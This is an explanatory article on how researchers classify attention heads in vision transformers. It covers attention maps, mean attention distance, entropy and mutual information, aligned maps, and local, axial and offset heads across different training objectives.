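# Classifying attention heads in vision transformers

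## Attention heads in a vision transformer and four ways to classify them

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google, 2020) set out the standard design, which changes as little as possible of the transformer that other researchers had built for machine translation. The early layers of a convolutional network, the older standard in computer vision, combine each point of an image only with its near neighbours. In a vision transformer, components called attention heads can pass information from any square to any other, starting in the first layer.

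A vision transformer of ordinary size has 144 heads, and nobody assigns a role to any of them. Training adjusts all their weights together towards a single objective, and researchers try to work out afterwards what each head does. They have produced many labels, such as local head, object head and sink head. These labels don't always fit together, often because researchers measured different things.

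### From pixels to tokens

In ViT-B/16, B stands for Base and 16 is the side of a patch in pixels. A 224×224-pixel image gives a 14×14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16×16×3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called the patch token, which also happens to have 768 entries. The name stays the same throughout the model, though every layer changes the vector's contents.

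The model also adds a learned position embedding to each patch token, with a separate embedding for each place in the grid. At the start of training, these embeddings contain no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

A class token is added to the 196 patch tokens. It doesn't correspond to any part of the image, and it starts as the same learned vector for every image. In the design of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, its final state represents the whole image and is the classifier's only input. This convention comes from language models, and averaging the final patch tokens instead works about as well.

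The 197 tokens then go through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention block with 12 heads, followed by a small network that processes each token separately, so only the heads can move information between patches. Both blocks add their result to the token instead of overwriting it. The model has 144 heads in total, compared with 384 in the Large model and 512 in the Huge model.

### Six ways to train the same architecture

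A vision transformer can be trained with different objectives, and a head's behaviour may depend on which one is used. Walmer, Suri and colleagues compared six training methods in *Teaching Matters* (2022), and most of the literature on heads uses one or more of them.

Supervised training teaches the model to predict human-assigned class labels for images. CLIP trains an image model alongside a text model to give an image and its own caption more similar vectors than mismatched pairs. DINO uses no labels. It trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network on different crops of the same image, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. MoCo trains the model to match two altered views of the same image from among views of other images. MAE hides three quarters of the patches and trains the model to reconstruct the missing pixels, using a separate decoder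 that is discarded after training. BEiT hides roughly 40% of the image and trains the model to predict a code from a fixed vocabulary for each hidden patch, without a separate decoder.

Supervised training, CLIP and DINO train the model through the class token, whereas MAE and BEiT set no objective for it and include it only as a placeholder. A study that inspects the class token's attention in all six models is therefore inspecting a token with a different role in each.

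### What one head computes

Write $x_j$ for the vector of token $j$ as it enters the attention block. A head has four learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and uses them in three steps:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}} \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

The query token $i$ is the token the head is updating, and $j$ runs over all 197 tokens, including $i$ itself. The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$. The length of the query and key vectors is $d$, which in ViT-B/16 is 768/12 = 64. The softmax turns the scores for one query into positive weights that sum to one. The head output is $h_i$, which the layer adds to token $i$.

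In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied small language models and pointed out that the query and key matrices in these formulas determine where a head reads, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there. They suggest imagining two runs of the model, recording all the attention weights in the first and holding them fixed at those values in the second. In the second run, a head only multiplies each token by the fixed matrix $W_O W_V$ and adds up the results in the recorded proportions. So two heads with identical attention weights can write different vectors, and two heads that copy the same kind of information can take it from different places.

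Heads in one layer run in parallel, and the layer adds up their outputs. Dosovitskiy and colleagues write this step as joining the outputs end to end and multiplying by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's output by its block, and adding the results is equivalent, so we can talk about a single head's contribution.

A single head may not be the right thing to label. Later layers receive the heads' outputs only as a sum, so training doesn't directly favor keeping one job inside one head. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studied transformers trained on artificial sequences for which the ideal computation was known in advance. It found that the task constrained what the heads contributed together but not how they divided it. A head that fits no category may be doing part of a job that several heads share.

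### Where it looks, why, what it writes, what fails without it

A classification can start from a head's attention weights $A_{ij}$, which show where it attends. Researchers measure how far across the image the weights extend, or how well they cover a hand-outlined object. This evidence takes the least computation to collect, because one pass of an image through the model produces the weights of all 144 heads.

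An attention map shows where a head attends, but not whether position or content makes it attend there. Token vectors carry information about both, and the query–key match can draw on either. Suppose a head attends mostly to the middle of the picture in photograph after photograph. It may favour those grid positions whatever they contain, or it may favour animals, which photographers tend to put in the centre, and the attention maps would look much the same. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to separate the query–key match into position and content components, or move the animal away from the centre.

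Heads can also be classified by what they write, as Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) do in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. They split the head's output at the class token into one term per source token, each equal to the attention weight times the transformed token, and compare the results with the vectors CLIP gives to phrases. The size of a term depends on both factors, so the patch with the highest attention weight may not affect the output most. A weight of 0.7 on a token whose transformed vector has length 1 contributes a vector of length 0.7, while a weight of 0.1 on a token whose transformed vector has length 10 contributes one of length 1.

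The remaining way to classify a head is by what fails without it. Researchers test this by ablation, which means removing the head's contribution and measuring what changes. They usually replace the head's output $h_i$ for the current image with the mean of $h_i$ over many images. Gandelsman and colleagues take the mean over the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and record the drop in classification accuracy. Setting the output to zero is simpler, but it also deletes whatever the head adds to every image alike, so the later layers receive an input unlike anything they met in training. Accuracy could then drop mostly because of that unfamiliar input, not because the model lost information about the image. Using the mean keeps the constant part and removes only what varies from image to image.

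Several choices affect what an ablation can show. Gandelsman and colleagues replace only a component's direct contribution to the final image vector, and later layers still receive the original output. This makes a head that mainly supplies later heads look dispensable, though it might not if the change also affected the rest of the model. The choice of measure also matters, since removing a head that tracks the number of objects in a picture may not reduce accuracy at naming the object. Heads can also duplicate one another, so removing one may change little while removing both may change a lot. Elhage and colleagues make a related point that a head may have a weight of zero in some role only because another head already fills it. A large drop in performance is therefore decent evidence that the model uses the head, but a small drop is weak evidence that it doesn't, and neither shows what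 the head does.

### Three readings of one attention matrix

Most published typologies classify heads by where they attend, but researchers don't all use the same numbers to do this. For one image, each head of ViT-B/16 produces a 197×197 table of attention weights, and all 144 heads together produce about 5.6 million weights. Row $i$ of the table, laid out as an image, is the attention map of query token $i$. Column $j$ holds the weight that token $j$ gets from each query, and its sum is the received attention of token $j$. Every token in a vision transformer can attend to every other, so the sum runs over all rows.

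A toy example shows how much the choice matters. The input is a class token and a picture made of three patches in a strip, with a bird in the right-hand patch. The weights below are invented, and each row sums to one.

| Query token | Class | Left | Middle | Right (bird) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Left | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
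| Right (bird) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Received attention | 1.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.25 |

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, use the rows of the patch queries to sort heads into local and global ones by mean attention distance. This is the distance from the query patch to the patches it attends to, weighted by attention and averaged over queries and images. In the toy case, the left patch puts 0.05 on a patch one step away and 0.05 on a patch two steps away, which gives 0.15. The middle patch scores 0.10 and the right patch 0.15, so the average is 0.13 patch widths, which makes the head very local. The measure ignores the class token because it has no position in the image. Roy Gosthipaty and Paul (2022), in *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, a tutorial with code, remove the class token's row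 and column without rescaling the rest, which in the toy case drops half of every patch's attention. With rescaling, the average would be 0.27, still far below the 0.89 of a head that spreads its weight evenly over the three patches.

Most object maps come from the class token's row. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), which introduced DINO, takes this row from each head of the last layer and keeps the patches that make up 60% of its weight. This gives a mask that can be compared with a hand-drawn outline. For the toy head, the procedure would keep only the bird patch, which holds 0.75 of the 0.95 that the class token gives to patches. *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers* (Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa, 2025) compares heads with human gaze by reducing the row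 to its peak, which is again the bird. By this reading, the toy head is an object head.

The head can also be classified by its columns. The class token receives 1.55 of the total weight of 4, the largest share, including half of every patch's attention. Someone looking for tokens that receive a large share of attention would call this a sink head.

The column reading has more than one version. Walmer and colleagues also build object masks by averaging the patch tokens' attention maps, which is a column mean without the class token's row. In the toy case, this gives every patch the same value, 0.50 divided by three, so the bird no longer stands out. The bird patch receives 1.25 in the full column, but 0.75 of that comes from the class token.

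These labels are all correct, because the class token can attend differently from the patches within the same head. Every row uses the same query and key matrices, but the class token's vector is unlike any patch token's, and the softmax normalises each row separately. In this head, "local" describes the patch queries and "object" describes the class query.

Each attention matrix also describes only one image, so labeling a head requires many images, and how researchers average over them matters. If the bird is in the left patch of the next image and the class token's attention follows it there, the averaged class-token map gives 0.425 to the left patch, 0.10 to the middle and 0.425 to the right, even though the head focused on one side in each image. The mean attention distance may be the same for both images, in which case it would not show that the attention moved.

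Which rows of the attention matrix matter depends partly on the layer. In a model whose output comes from the class token alone, the patch rows of the last layer update patch tokens that no later component uses, so a distance computed from those rows describes weights that cannot affect the output. The class token's row in the same layer affects the output directly. In earlier layers both matter, because the class token later collects what the patches have gathered. The last layer's patch rows also matter to people who use the patch tokens themselves for tasks such as segmentation (outlining objects pixel by pixel). *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) describes the class token's row as a noisy guide to objects and analyses all the heads of the model instead.

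## Mean attention distance: local and global heads

Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced mean attention distance in the same paper as the vision transformer, and later studies of local and global heads build on this measure.

### How to compute it

The calculation starts with one head's attention matrix for one image, without the class token's row and column. What remains of each row no longer sums to one. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, restore the sum by dividing each weight by the total that remains in its row:

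$$\tilde A_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_{k} A_{ik}}$$

Here $i$, $j$ and $k$ run over the $N$ patches only. The next step multiplies each weight by the straight-line distance between the two patches, adds up the products for each query, and averages over the queries:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde A_{ij}\,\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert$$

The vector $p_i$ holds the row and column of patch $i$ in the grid. Averaging $D$ over many images gives the head's score.

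Roy Gosthipaty and Paul skip the rescaling, which can change a head's label. Suppose a head in ViT-B/16 puts half of each patch's attention on the class token and spreads the other half evenly over the 196 patches. With rescaling, it scores 7.3 patch widths, the same as a head that ignores the class token and attends to every patch equally. Without rescaling, it scores 3.6 and could be labeled fairly local. So when the unscaled score falls from one layer to the next, the patches may just be attending more to the class token.

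Papers also use different units, so scores have to be converted before they can be compared. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measure distance in pixels on an image 224 pixels wide, where neighbouring patches of ViT-B/16 are 16 pixels apart. Walmer and colleagues scale the grid to a 1×1 square, which makes the same step about 1/14. Santiago Toledo and Martínez divide by the diagonal of the grid, so that no score can exceed 1. A head that attends evenly to a 14×14 grid has a mean distance of 7.3 patches, which is 116 pixels, about 0.52 on the unit square, or 0.40 on the diagonal scale.

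### A worked example on nine patches

In a 3×3 grid with neighbouring patches one unit apart, a head that attends uniformly gives each of the nine patches a weight of 1/9. When the query is the centre patch, the patch itself is at distance 0, its four neighbours are at distance 1 and the four corners are at distance √2, or about 1.41. The weighted sum of the distances is (4 × 1 + 4 × 1.41)/9, or about 1.07.

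When the query is a corner patch, two patches lie at distance 1, one at 1.41, two at 2, two at 2.24 and one at 2.83. These distances add up to 14.71, and dividing by nine gives 1.63. A patch in the middle of a side scores 1.37, and the average over all nine queries is 1.45. The head attends the same way for every query, but the corner scores about 50% higher than the centre because more of the picture is far away.

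Heads that behave very differently can also get the same score. Suppose the query is the top-left patch. A head that puts all its weight on the patch immediately to the right scores 1 × 1 = 1.0. Another head puts no weight on that neighbour and splits its weight equally between the query patch itself and the patch at the far end of the row, two steps away. It scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. In the 14×14 grid of ViT-B/16, every patch has another patch two steps away, so two heads could differ in this way at every query and still get the same score.

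### The first measurements

Dosovitskiy and colleagues computed mean attention distance on 128 images, in a model with 16 heads per layer. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to much of the image, and others attended only to small regions at or near the query patch. The distances grew with depth, and in the second half of the network most heads attended widely.

They also measured hybrid models, in which a convolutional network processes the image before the transformer does. Local heads were less pronounced in these models, and they suggest that such heads do a job similar to that of early convolutional layers. This is a reasonable guess, because if a convolution has already combined neighbouring points, the transformer has less need to do so.

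Raghu and colleagues repeated the measurement on 5,000 images, using models trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal dataset of about 300 million labelled images. They plotted the two lowest and the two highest layers of ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14. The lowest layers had both local and global heads, and every head in the highest layers was global.

They then tested whether a head's mean attention distance is related to its output. They ordered the first layer's heads by distance, formed subsets from the most local to the most global, and compared each subset's output with the early layers of a ResNet, a standard convolutional network. They used centred kernel alignment, which takes a shared set of images, measures how similar each pair is within each representation, and scores how well the two sets of similarities agree. The most local heads agreed best with the early ResNet layers, and agreement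 fell steadily as mean distance grew. This is decent evidence that local and global heads compute different things, but showing that the model needs either kind would require ablation.

A token can stay mostly local even when global heads contribute to it, because each layer adds the heads' outputs to what the token already held. Raghu and colleagues used gradients averaged over 32 images to measure how strongly each part of the input influences the token at the centre of the grid. In the later layers of ViT-B/32, the token's own patch was not the main influence on the attention block's output, but it was again the main influence on the token once the layer had added that output.

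### Data and augmentation

Training does not always produce local heads. Raghu and colleagues found that the lowest layers of Large and Huge models trained only on ImageNet, about 1.3 million images, did not learn to attend locally. These models were also much less accurate than those trained on JFT-300M, and the researchers suggest that using local information early is important for good performance.

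ViT-B/32, a smaller model with larger patches, kept its local heads when trained on ImageNet alone and performed about equally well with either data set. Raghu and colleagues take this as further evidence that accuracy and local heads are connected, since each model either kept both or lost both. But the comparison covers only three models, and a common cause could produce the same pattern. For example, a model with too many parameters for its data might fail both to learn local attention and to generalise, without the first failure causing the second.

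Santiago Toledo and Martínez found a case in which accuracy and the presence of local heads did not go together. They trained a small transformer, with 8 layers of 8 heads and 2.4 million parameters, on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. They varied three training techniques. AutoAugment changes the colours and geometry of the images, label smoothing softens the target labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area. They tested all eight combinations, four of which are in the table. The third column shows the score of the most local head in the model, as a fraction of the grid's diagonal.

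| Training techniques | Accuracy | Shortest mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 48.5% | 0.316 |
| AutoAugment only | 55.2% | 0.254 |
| CutMix only | 55.1% | 0.021 |
| All three | 63.4% | 0.008 |

AutoAugment and CutMix raised accuracy by the same amount, but only CutMix produced strongly local heads. Across all eight combinations, the most local head scored 0.024 or less whenever the recipe included CutMix, and 0.210 or more whenever it did not. So a model can become more accurate without developing local heads, at least at this scale.

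On an 8×8 grid, a head that scores 0.008 keeps at least 92% of its weight on the query patch, because any weight that leaves the patch has to travel at least one step, or 0.101 of the diagonal. The paper describes this head as attending to immediately adjacent patches, but it attends almost entirely to the patch it is updating.

They attribute the effect to CutMix forcing the model to classify from part of an image, which rewards features it can extract from a small neighbourhood. Another possible explanation is that attending far across a CutMix image risks mixing information from two unrelated photographs. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also used only one small model, with one training run per condition, and tested every combination of the three techniques only on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 the three techniques together lowered the shortest distance from 0.317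 to 0.199, and on Tiny-ImageNet from 0.301 to 0.244. The lowered distances still correspond to two patches or more, so the near-total collapse to the query patch may be specific to CIFAR-100.

Using 1,000 ImageNet images, Roy Gosthipaty and Paul found that a vision transformer trained partly to imitate a convolutional network had shorter attention distances than one that was not, which fits the idea that the teacher passes on some of its locality. They also found that a larger pretraining set gave more global attention. Raghu and colleagues' apparently opposite result concerns the lowest layers of Large and Huge models, whereas Roy Gosthipaty and Paul compare Base models trained on ImageNet or its larger superset, ImageNet-21k. More data could make the shortest attention distances shorter and the longest ones longer, though neither study tests this.

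### Training objective

Walmer and colleagues measured mean attention distance in their six ViT-B/16 models, again on 5,000 images. In all six, the first layers had a larger share of global heads, and the average distance then dipped around layers 3–6. In the supervised, CLIP, DINO and MoCo models, the distance rose again and the last layers contained only global heads. In the MAE and BEiT models, the late layers kept a mixture of local and global heads, and the average stayed lower. Walmer and colleagues think this is because a model that reconstructs hidden patches has to attend to every region of the image, whereas the other models can concentrate on the main object.

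They present the dip as contrary to Raghu's result, but the conflict is small because Raghu and colleagues plotted only the two lowest and two highest layers, where a dip in between could not appear. The dip conflicts more directly with the result of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who measured every layer and reported that distance increases with depth for all heads. Their model was trained on different data and they measured distance on far fewer images, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

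In an appendix, Walmer and colleagues extended the comparison to 20 models, from Small to Huge and with patches from 8 to 32 pixels wide. The order of local and global processing depended on the training method and hardly changed with model size or patch size. Training method is partly confounded with training data, since CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images and the supervised models from ImageNet-21k. But DINO, MoCo, MAE and BEiT all learned from ImageNet without labels, and DINO and MoCo still differ from MAE and BEiT, so the objective probably accounts for the difference in late layers.

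Distance doesn't show how much the late global heads differ from one another. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park et al., 2023) compared MoCo with SimMIM, which reconstructs hidden patches as MAE does but without a deep separate decoder. MoCo's distances were longer, especially in later layers, which agrees with Walmer's result. The paper also plotted the attention maps of two query patches in different parts of the same picture. The two maps were almost identical in MoCo, both tracing the shape of the same object, whereas in SimMIM each map depended on its query patch.

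To measure this, Park and colleagues imagine choosing a query patch $q$ at random and then choosing an attended patch $k$ with probability equal to its attention weight. They compute the normalised mutual information of the two:

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

The numerator $I(q,k)$ measures how much the query's identity reveals about which patch the head attends to. The entropies $H(q)$ and $H(k)$ measure how spread out the queries and the attended patches are, and dividing by them keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. The ratio is 0 when every query has the same attention map and 1 when each query attends to a single patch that no other query attends to.

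In the later layers, MoCo's ratio was much lower than SimMIM's. DINO behaved like MoCo, while BEiT and MAE behaved like SimMIM. The outputs of different heads in the same layer were also more alike under MoCo, and using a model with more heads hardly made them more diverse. This is a problem for classifying heads, because twelve labels in a late MoCo layer may all describe nearly the same pattern.

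A few heads in the third layer of MoCo are exceptions. Their ratio is close to 1, and they attend locally and depend strongly on the query. They raise the layer's average so much that MoCo looks similar to SimMIM there. A layer average can therefore be far from the value of every head in the layer.

Park and colleagues also forced MoCo's heads to be local by masking the attention so that each patch could attend only to a limited neighbourhood. As they shrank the neighbourhood, the accuracy of a linear classifier on top of the frozen model fell, but accuracy after fine-tuning, which continues to train all the weights, rose.

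Park and colleagues combined the two patterns by training a model with 80% of the weight on SimMIM's objective and 20% on MoCo's. Its early heads depended on the query and its late heads did not, and it outperformed models trained on either objective alone in both linear classification and fine-tuning. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) proves a similar division. Under its assumptions about the images, MAE learns diverse attention patterns, while contrastive learning collapses to global ones.

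A head's type can also change after pretraining. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned SimMIM on class labels, the mutual information in its later layers fell sharply, which they attribute to those layers capturing more global information. Fine-tuning may explain a disagreement about BEiT. Walmer and colleagues measured BEiT before any fine-tuning and found both local and global heads in its late layers, while *Resilience of Vision Transformers for Domain Generalisation* (2025) describes its upper layers as mostly global.

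### Newer encoders

In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) measured attention in ViT-L/16 models they trained on ImageNet with MAE and with DINOv3. DINOv3 is the 2025 successor to DINO, and its training also sets an objective for the patch tokens. With ordinary training, DINOv3 showed a dip like the one Walmer and colleagues found. Its attention distance was shortest around layer 11 of 24, then rose through much of the remaining depth.

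They also trained models that grew from four layers to 24 by repeatedly inserting copies of existing layers. The final architecture, data and number of steps were the same as in ordinary training, but the depth at which the models attended locally was different. The grown DINOv3 models reached their local phase around layers 3–6 of 24. MAE models that grew by appending copies of their last four layers developed a cycle that repeated every four layers. The first layer of each group attended far across the image with little dependence on the query, and the third attended to a small area that depended strongly on the query.

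The cycle persisted through a run of 500,000 steps, even as the copied layers' weights became less alike. It did no obvious harm, since linear-classifier accuracy on the MAE model rose from 60.3% to 63.6% after growth in the standard 50,000-step run. Walmer's conclusion that the training method largely determines the order of local and global processing therefore holds for models trained at full depth from the start, but in models that grow, the same objective can produce a different order.

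In some newer encoders, the heads in later layers differ little in attention distance. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) compares heads that rebuild information about position with heads that carry it onward, in blocks 6–11 of four models, one of them a DINOv3 ViT-B. In all four models, the top two rebuilding heads had a shorter mean attention distance than the top two carrying heads, by 0.05 to 0.87 patches, though one might expect the opposite. With at most two heads in each group and 64 images, the paper reports only the direction of this difference.

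The paper also gives each gap as a share of the largest difference between any two heads in the model. Dividing the gap by that share gives the largest difference, which is about 2.1 patches in DINOv3 and roughly one patch in the other three models. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a 14×14 grid has a mean attention distance of 7.3 patches, so the heads in each model are close together. Any cutoff between local and global heads would therefore separate heads with similar distances.

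### Different heads with the same distance

A head can have a long mean attention distance because it selects one remote patch or because it spreads its weight over the whole image. To separate these cases, Santiago Toledo and Martínez also measure the entropy of each row of the attention matrix, divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 when a query puts all its weight on one patch and 1 when it attends to all patches equally. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues use distance and entropy together with mutual information.

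The table gives all three numbers for idealised heads on a 14×14 grid. The values leave out the small corrections for edge patches that have no partner in the required position.

| What every query patch does | Mean distance (patches) | Entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends only to itself | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attends to the patch one step to its left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Splits its weight between itself and a patch two steps away | 1 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
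| Attends to all patches equally | 7.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Attends to one shared patch at the centre | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Attends to one shared patch in a corner | 10.1 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy separates the two heads that score 1.0, and it separates even attention from attention to one shared patch. Mutual information doesn't do the latter, because in both cases the query reveals nothing about where the head attends. (For a single shared patch the normalised ratio is strictly 0/0, but the mutual information itself is zero.)

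The last two rows matter because real models can have sinks, tokens that collect a lot of attention from everywhere. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) describes a head in SigLIP, an image model that learns from captions as CLIP does, that sends about a third of every patch's attention to a single patch. SigLIP has no class token that could absorb this attention. On a 14×14 grid, that third would add between 1.8 and 3.4 patches to the mean distance, depending on whether the sink is at the centre or in a corner. The head would look more global, even though the sink is unrelated to the query.

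None of the three numbers measures direction. Heads that attend one step to the left and one step to the right have the same row in the table, though a model would use them differently to determine which of two features is on the left. Walmer and colleagues found such offset heads, which distance alone would not have revealed, by aligning attention maps on the query patch.

Mean attention distance indicates the size of the attended area only when that area is centred on the query, although people often treat it as a measure of size, by analogy with the receptive field of a convolutional network. A head that attends to a single patch five steps away has an attended area of one patch but a mean distance of 5. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), which studies transformers that use single pixels as tokens, therefore adds a second measure, the mean attention offset, which is the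 distance from the query to the centre of the attended area. A head that splits its weight equally between its left and right neighbours has a mean distance of 1 but an offset of 0. In an early layer of the pixel model, the attention maps were small and focused but lay far from the query.

Averaging over queries also hides how attention distance varies with the query's position in the image. In the 14×14 grid, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores 5.4 for a query at the centre and 10.1 for a query in a corner. Differences between heads can be smaller than this. The average won't show that a head attends locally near the edges and broadly in the middle, and a head that does the opposite may get a similar score.

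Patch size affects the mean attention distance of local heads more than that of global heads. In an image 224 pixels wide, a head that attends to the next patch has a mean distance of 8 pixels with 8-pixel patches and 32 pixels with 32-pixel patches, while uniform attention has a mean distance of roughly half the image's width in both cases. Scaling the grid to a unit square doesn't remove this difference, because one step is a larger fraction of a coarser grid. Measuring distance in patches makes the two local heads equal, but uniform attention then has a mean distance about four times as large on the finer grid. The right unit depends on whether the goal is to measure distance in tokens or distance across the image.

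There is no agreed score at which a head stops being local. Dosovitskiy et al., Raghu et al. and Walmer et al. plot each head's distance and describe the pattern without setting a cut-off. On the 8×8 grid used by Santiago Toledo and Martínez, a head that attends equally to every patch scores about 0.42 of the diagonal. Without the three techniques, some heads in their CIFAR-100 model reached 0.59, so they must have been selecting distant patches. Dividing heads into only local and global puts these heads in the same class as one that averages all patches.

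## Forms of local attention: self, neighbourhood, row or column, and offset heads

Mean attention distance ignores direction. Walmer and colleagues introduced aligned attention maps, which show direction and reveal several kinds of local head.

### Aligned averaging

An ordinary average of a head's attention maps over queries hides local attention. If a head always attends one patch to the left of the query, for example, the bright spot in its map moves with the query, so the average is almost flat.

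Walmer and colleagues first shift each map so that the query patch sits in the centre, and then take the average. In the example, this leaves a single bright cell immediately to the left of the centre. They did this for every patch in 5,000 ImageNet images, so in ViT-B/16 the picture of one head combines 980,000 maps. The value in each cell is roughly

$$\bar A(\delta) = \text{the mean of } A_{ij} \text{ over all pairs of patches with } p_j - p_i = \delta$$

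where $\delta$ is an offset such as "one column to the left" and $p_i$ is the row and column of patch $i$.

An offset from a patch can fall outside the grid. On a 14×14 grid, 182 of the 196 patches have a left neighbour, but only one has a patch 13 rows and 13 columns away in a given diagonal direction. The outer cells of an aligned map therefore depend on few queries, while the cells near the centre, where the local forms appear, depend on nearly all of them.

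Aligned maps are good for finding heads with a fixed pattern, but they average over images and so hide variation between them. A head that attends to whichever neighbour belongs to the same object as the query would appear as a symmetric blob around the centre, even though its attention may not be symmetric in any single image. *Objects as Addresses* describes heads that do follow objects. It computes the average position that each patch attends to and draws an arrow from the patch to that position. In an offset head, all the arrows would have the same length and direction, except at the edge of the grid. In the heads that the paper selects, patches on the same object tend to have similar destinations, so the arrows change with the image.

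### Four local forms

Walmer and colleagues describe four forms of local attention. The table gives invented weights for an idealised head of each form when the query patch is away from the edges.

| Form | Self | Left | Right | Above | Below | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.32 on the four diagonal neighbours |
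| Axial (row) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 further along the row |
| Offset (left) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A strict local head attends almost entirely to the query patch, so its aligned map has one bright cell at the centre. The most local head in Santiago Toledo and Martínez's CIFAR-100 model does this. A soft local head attends to a wider neighbourhood, and its map looks like a round blob. An axial head attends along the query's row or column, and its map looks like a bar, or a cross if it attends along both.

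An offset head attends to a point or small region to one side of the query. Walmer and colleagues found several offset heads in each of their six main models, and later in all 20 models of their larger comparison. In the supervised, CLIP, DINO and MoCo models, these heads typically occur only in the first three to six layers. MAE and BEiT also have them in deeper layers, which fits the mixture of local and global heads there. For example, the MAE ViT-B/16 has one in layer 11 of 12. Most offsets are horizontal or vertical, but some larger models also have diagonal ones.

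Axial heads would be easy to build in a model that stores a patch's row and column separately, and *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* found this kind of storage in four ViT-B models with learned position embeddings. The study trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each token vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the supervised model, about 20 of the 3,840 features carried most of the position information, and nearly all of those responded to one or two adjacent rows or columns. Deleting the row features made a patch's row much harder to read from its vector but left its column readable, and deleting the column features did the reverse. A head whose query–key match used only the row features would attend along a row, though the study doesn't trace any axial head back to these features.

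The same paper reports another kind of axis specialisation in models with rotary position encoding. These models rotate the queries and keys in every layer by angles that depend on row and column, instead of adding a position embedding to the patches. The researchers switched the rotations off in the first six layers, restored them in the last six, and measured how much position information came back. They then repeated the test with the rotations still off for the head with the same number in each of the last six layers. In one ViT-B, this lowered accuracy by 5.2 points at reading the row and 0.1 points at reading the column. The result describes six heads together. It also measures only the information they restore, and a head could restore row information without having a bar-shaped attention map.

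### Why a model might need offset heads

Walmer and colleagues believe that offset heads are "absolutely necessary" in vision transformers. A convolution has separate weights for the points to the left and right, so it can easily test whether two features occur side by side in a particular order. A vision transformer has no such built-in test, and a symmetric local head can't provide one.

Suppose the query patch shows a bird's eye. In one photograph, the patch on its left shows the beak and the patch on its right shows sky, and in another the two are swapped. The soft head in the table gives both neighbours a weight of 0.12, so later layers receive the same output for both birds, 0.12 times the transformed beak vector plus 0.12 times the transformed sky vector. The offset head outputs mostly the transformed beak vector for the first bird and mostly the transformed sky vector for the second.

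Token vectors also carry position, but copying it doesn't immediately solve the problem. If the beak vector is the sum of a content part and a column part, the soft head's output for both birds contains "beak", "sky", "left column" and "right column", and nothing links the beak to its column.

A transformer could get around this in at least two ways. An earlier layer could build a feature that responds only to a beak in a certain column, and a symmetric head could copy that feature. Or a head could attend to any nearby beak and copy its column, and the small network after the attention block could compare that column with the query patch's. Both would be more complicated than an offset head, and the first would need many features. So the argument gives a good reason to expect offset heads, but it doesn't show that a model needs them to tell left from right.

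Offset heads appear in all 20 models, but that doesn't show they are necessary either. The models share an architecture and were trained on photographs, and offset heads may simply be easy to learn under those conditions. To test necessity, researchers would have to prevent a model from forming offset heads, or remove them all and train it further.

### Nine heads and a 3×3 convolution

The theory behind offset heads is older than their discovery in vision transformers. In *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019) proved that an attention layer with $K^2$ heads can reproduce any convolution with a $K \times K$ kernel, the grid of weights applied around each point. In the proof, each head attends to exactly one offset, and together the heads cover the kernel.

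The proof uses attention scores that depend only on relative position. For a head with target offset $\Delta$, the score for a pixel at offset $\delta$ from the query is, up to a constant,

$$s(\delta) = -\alpha\,\lVert \delta - \Delta \rVert^2$$

This score is highest at the target pixel, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it falls off. Away from the image edges, the softmax gives the target about 32% of the weight when $\alpha = 1$ and 97% when $\alpha = 5$. The weight only approaches 100% as $\alpha$ grows, but Cordonnier and colleagues calculate that $\alpha = 46$ is enough to reach 100% in 32-bit arithmetic, because the other weights round to zero.

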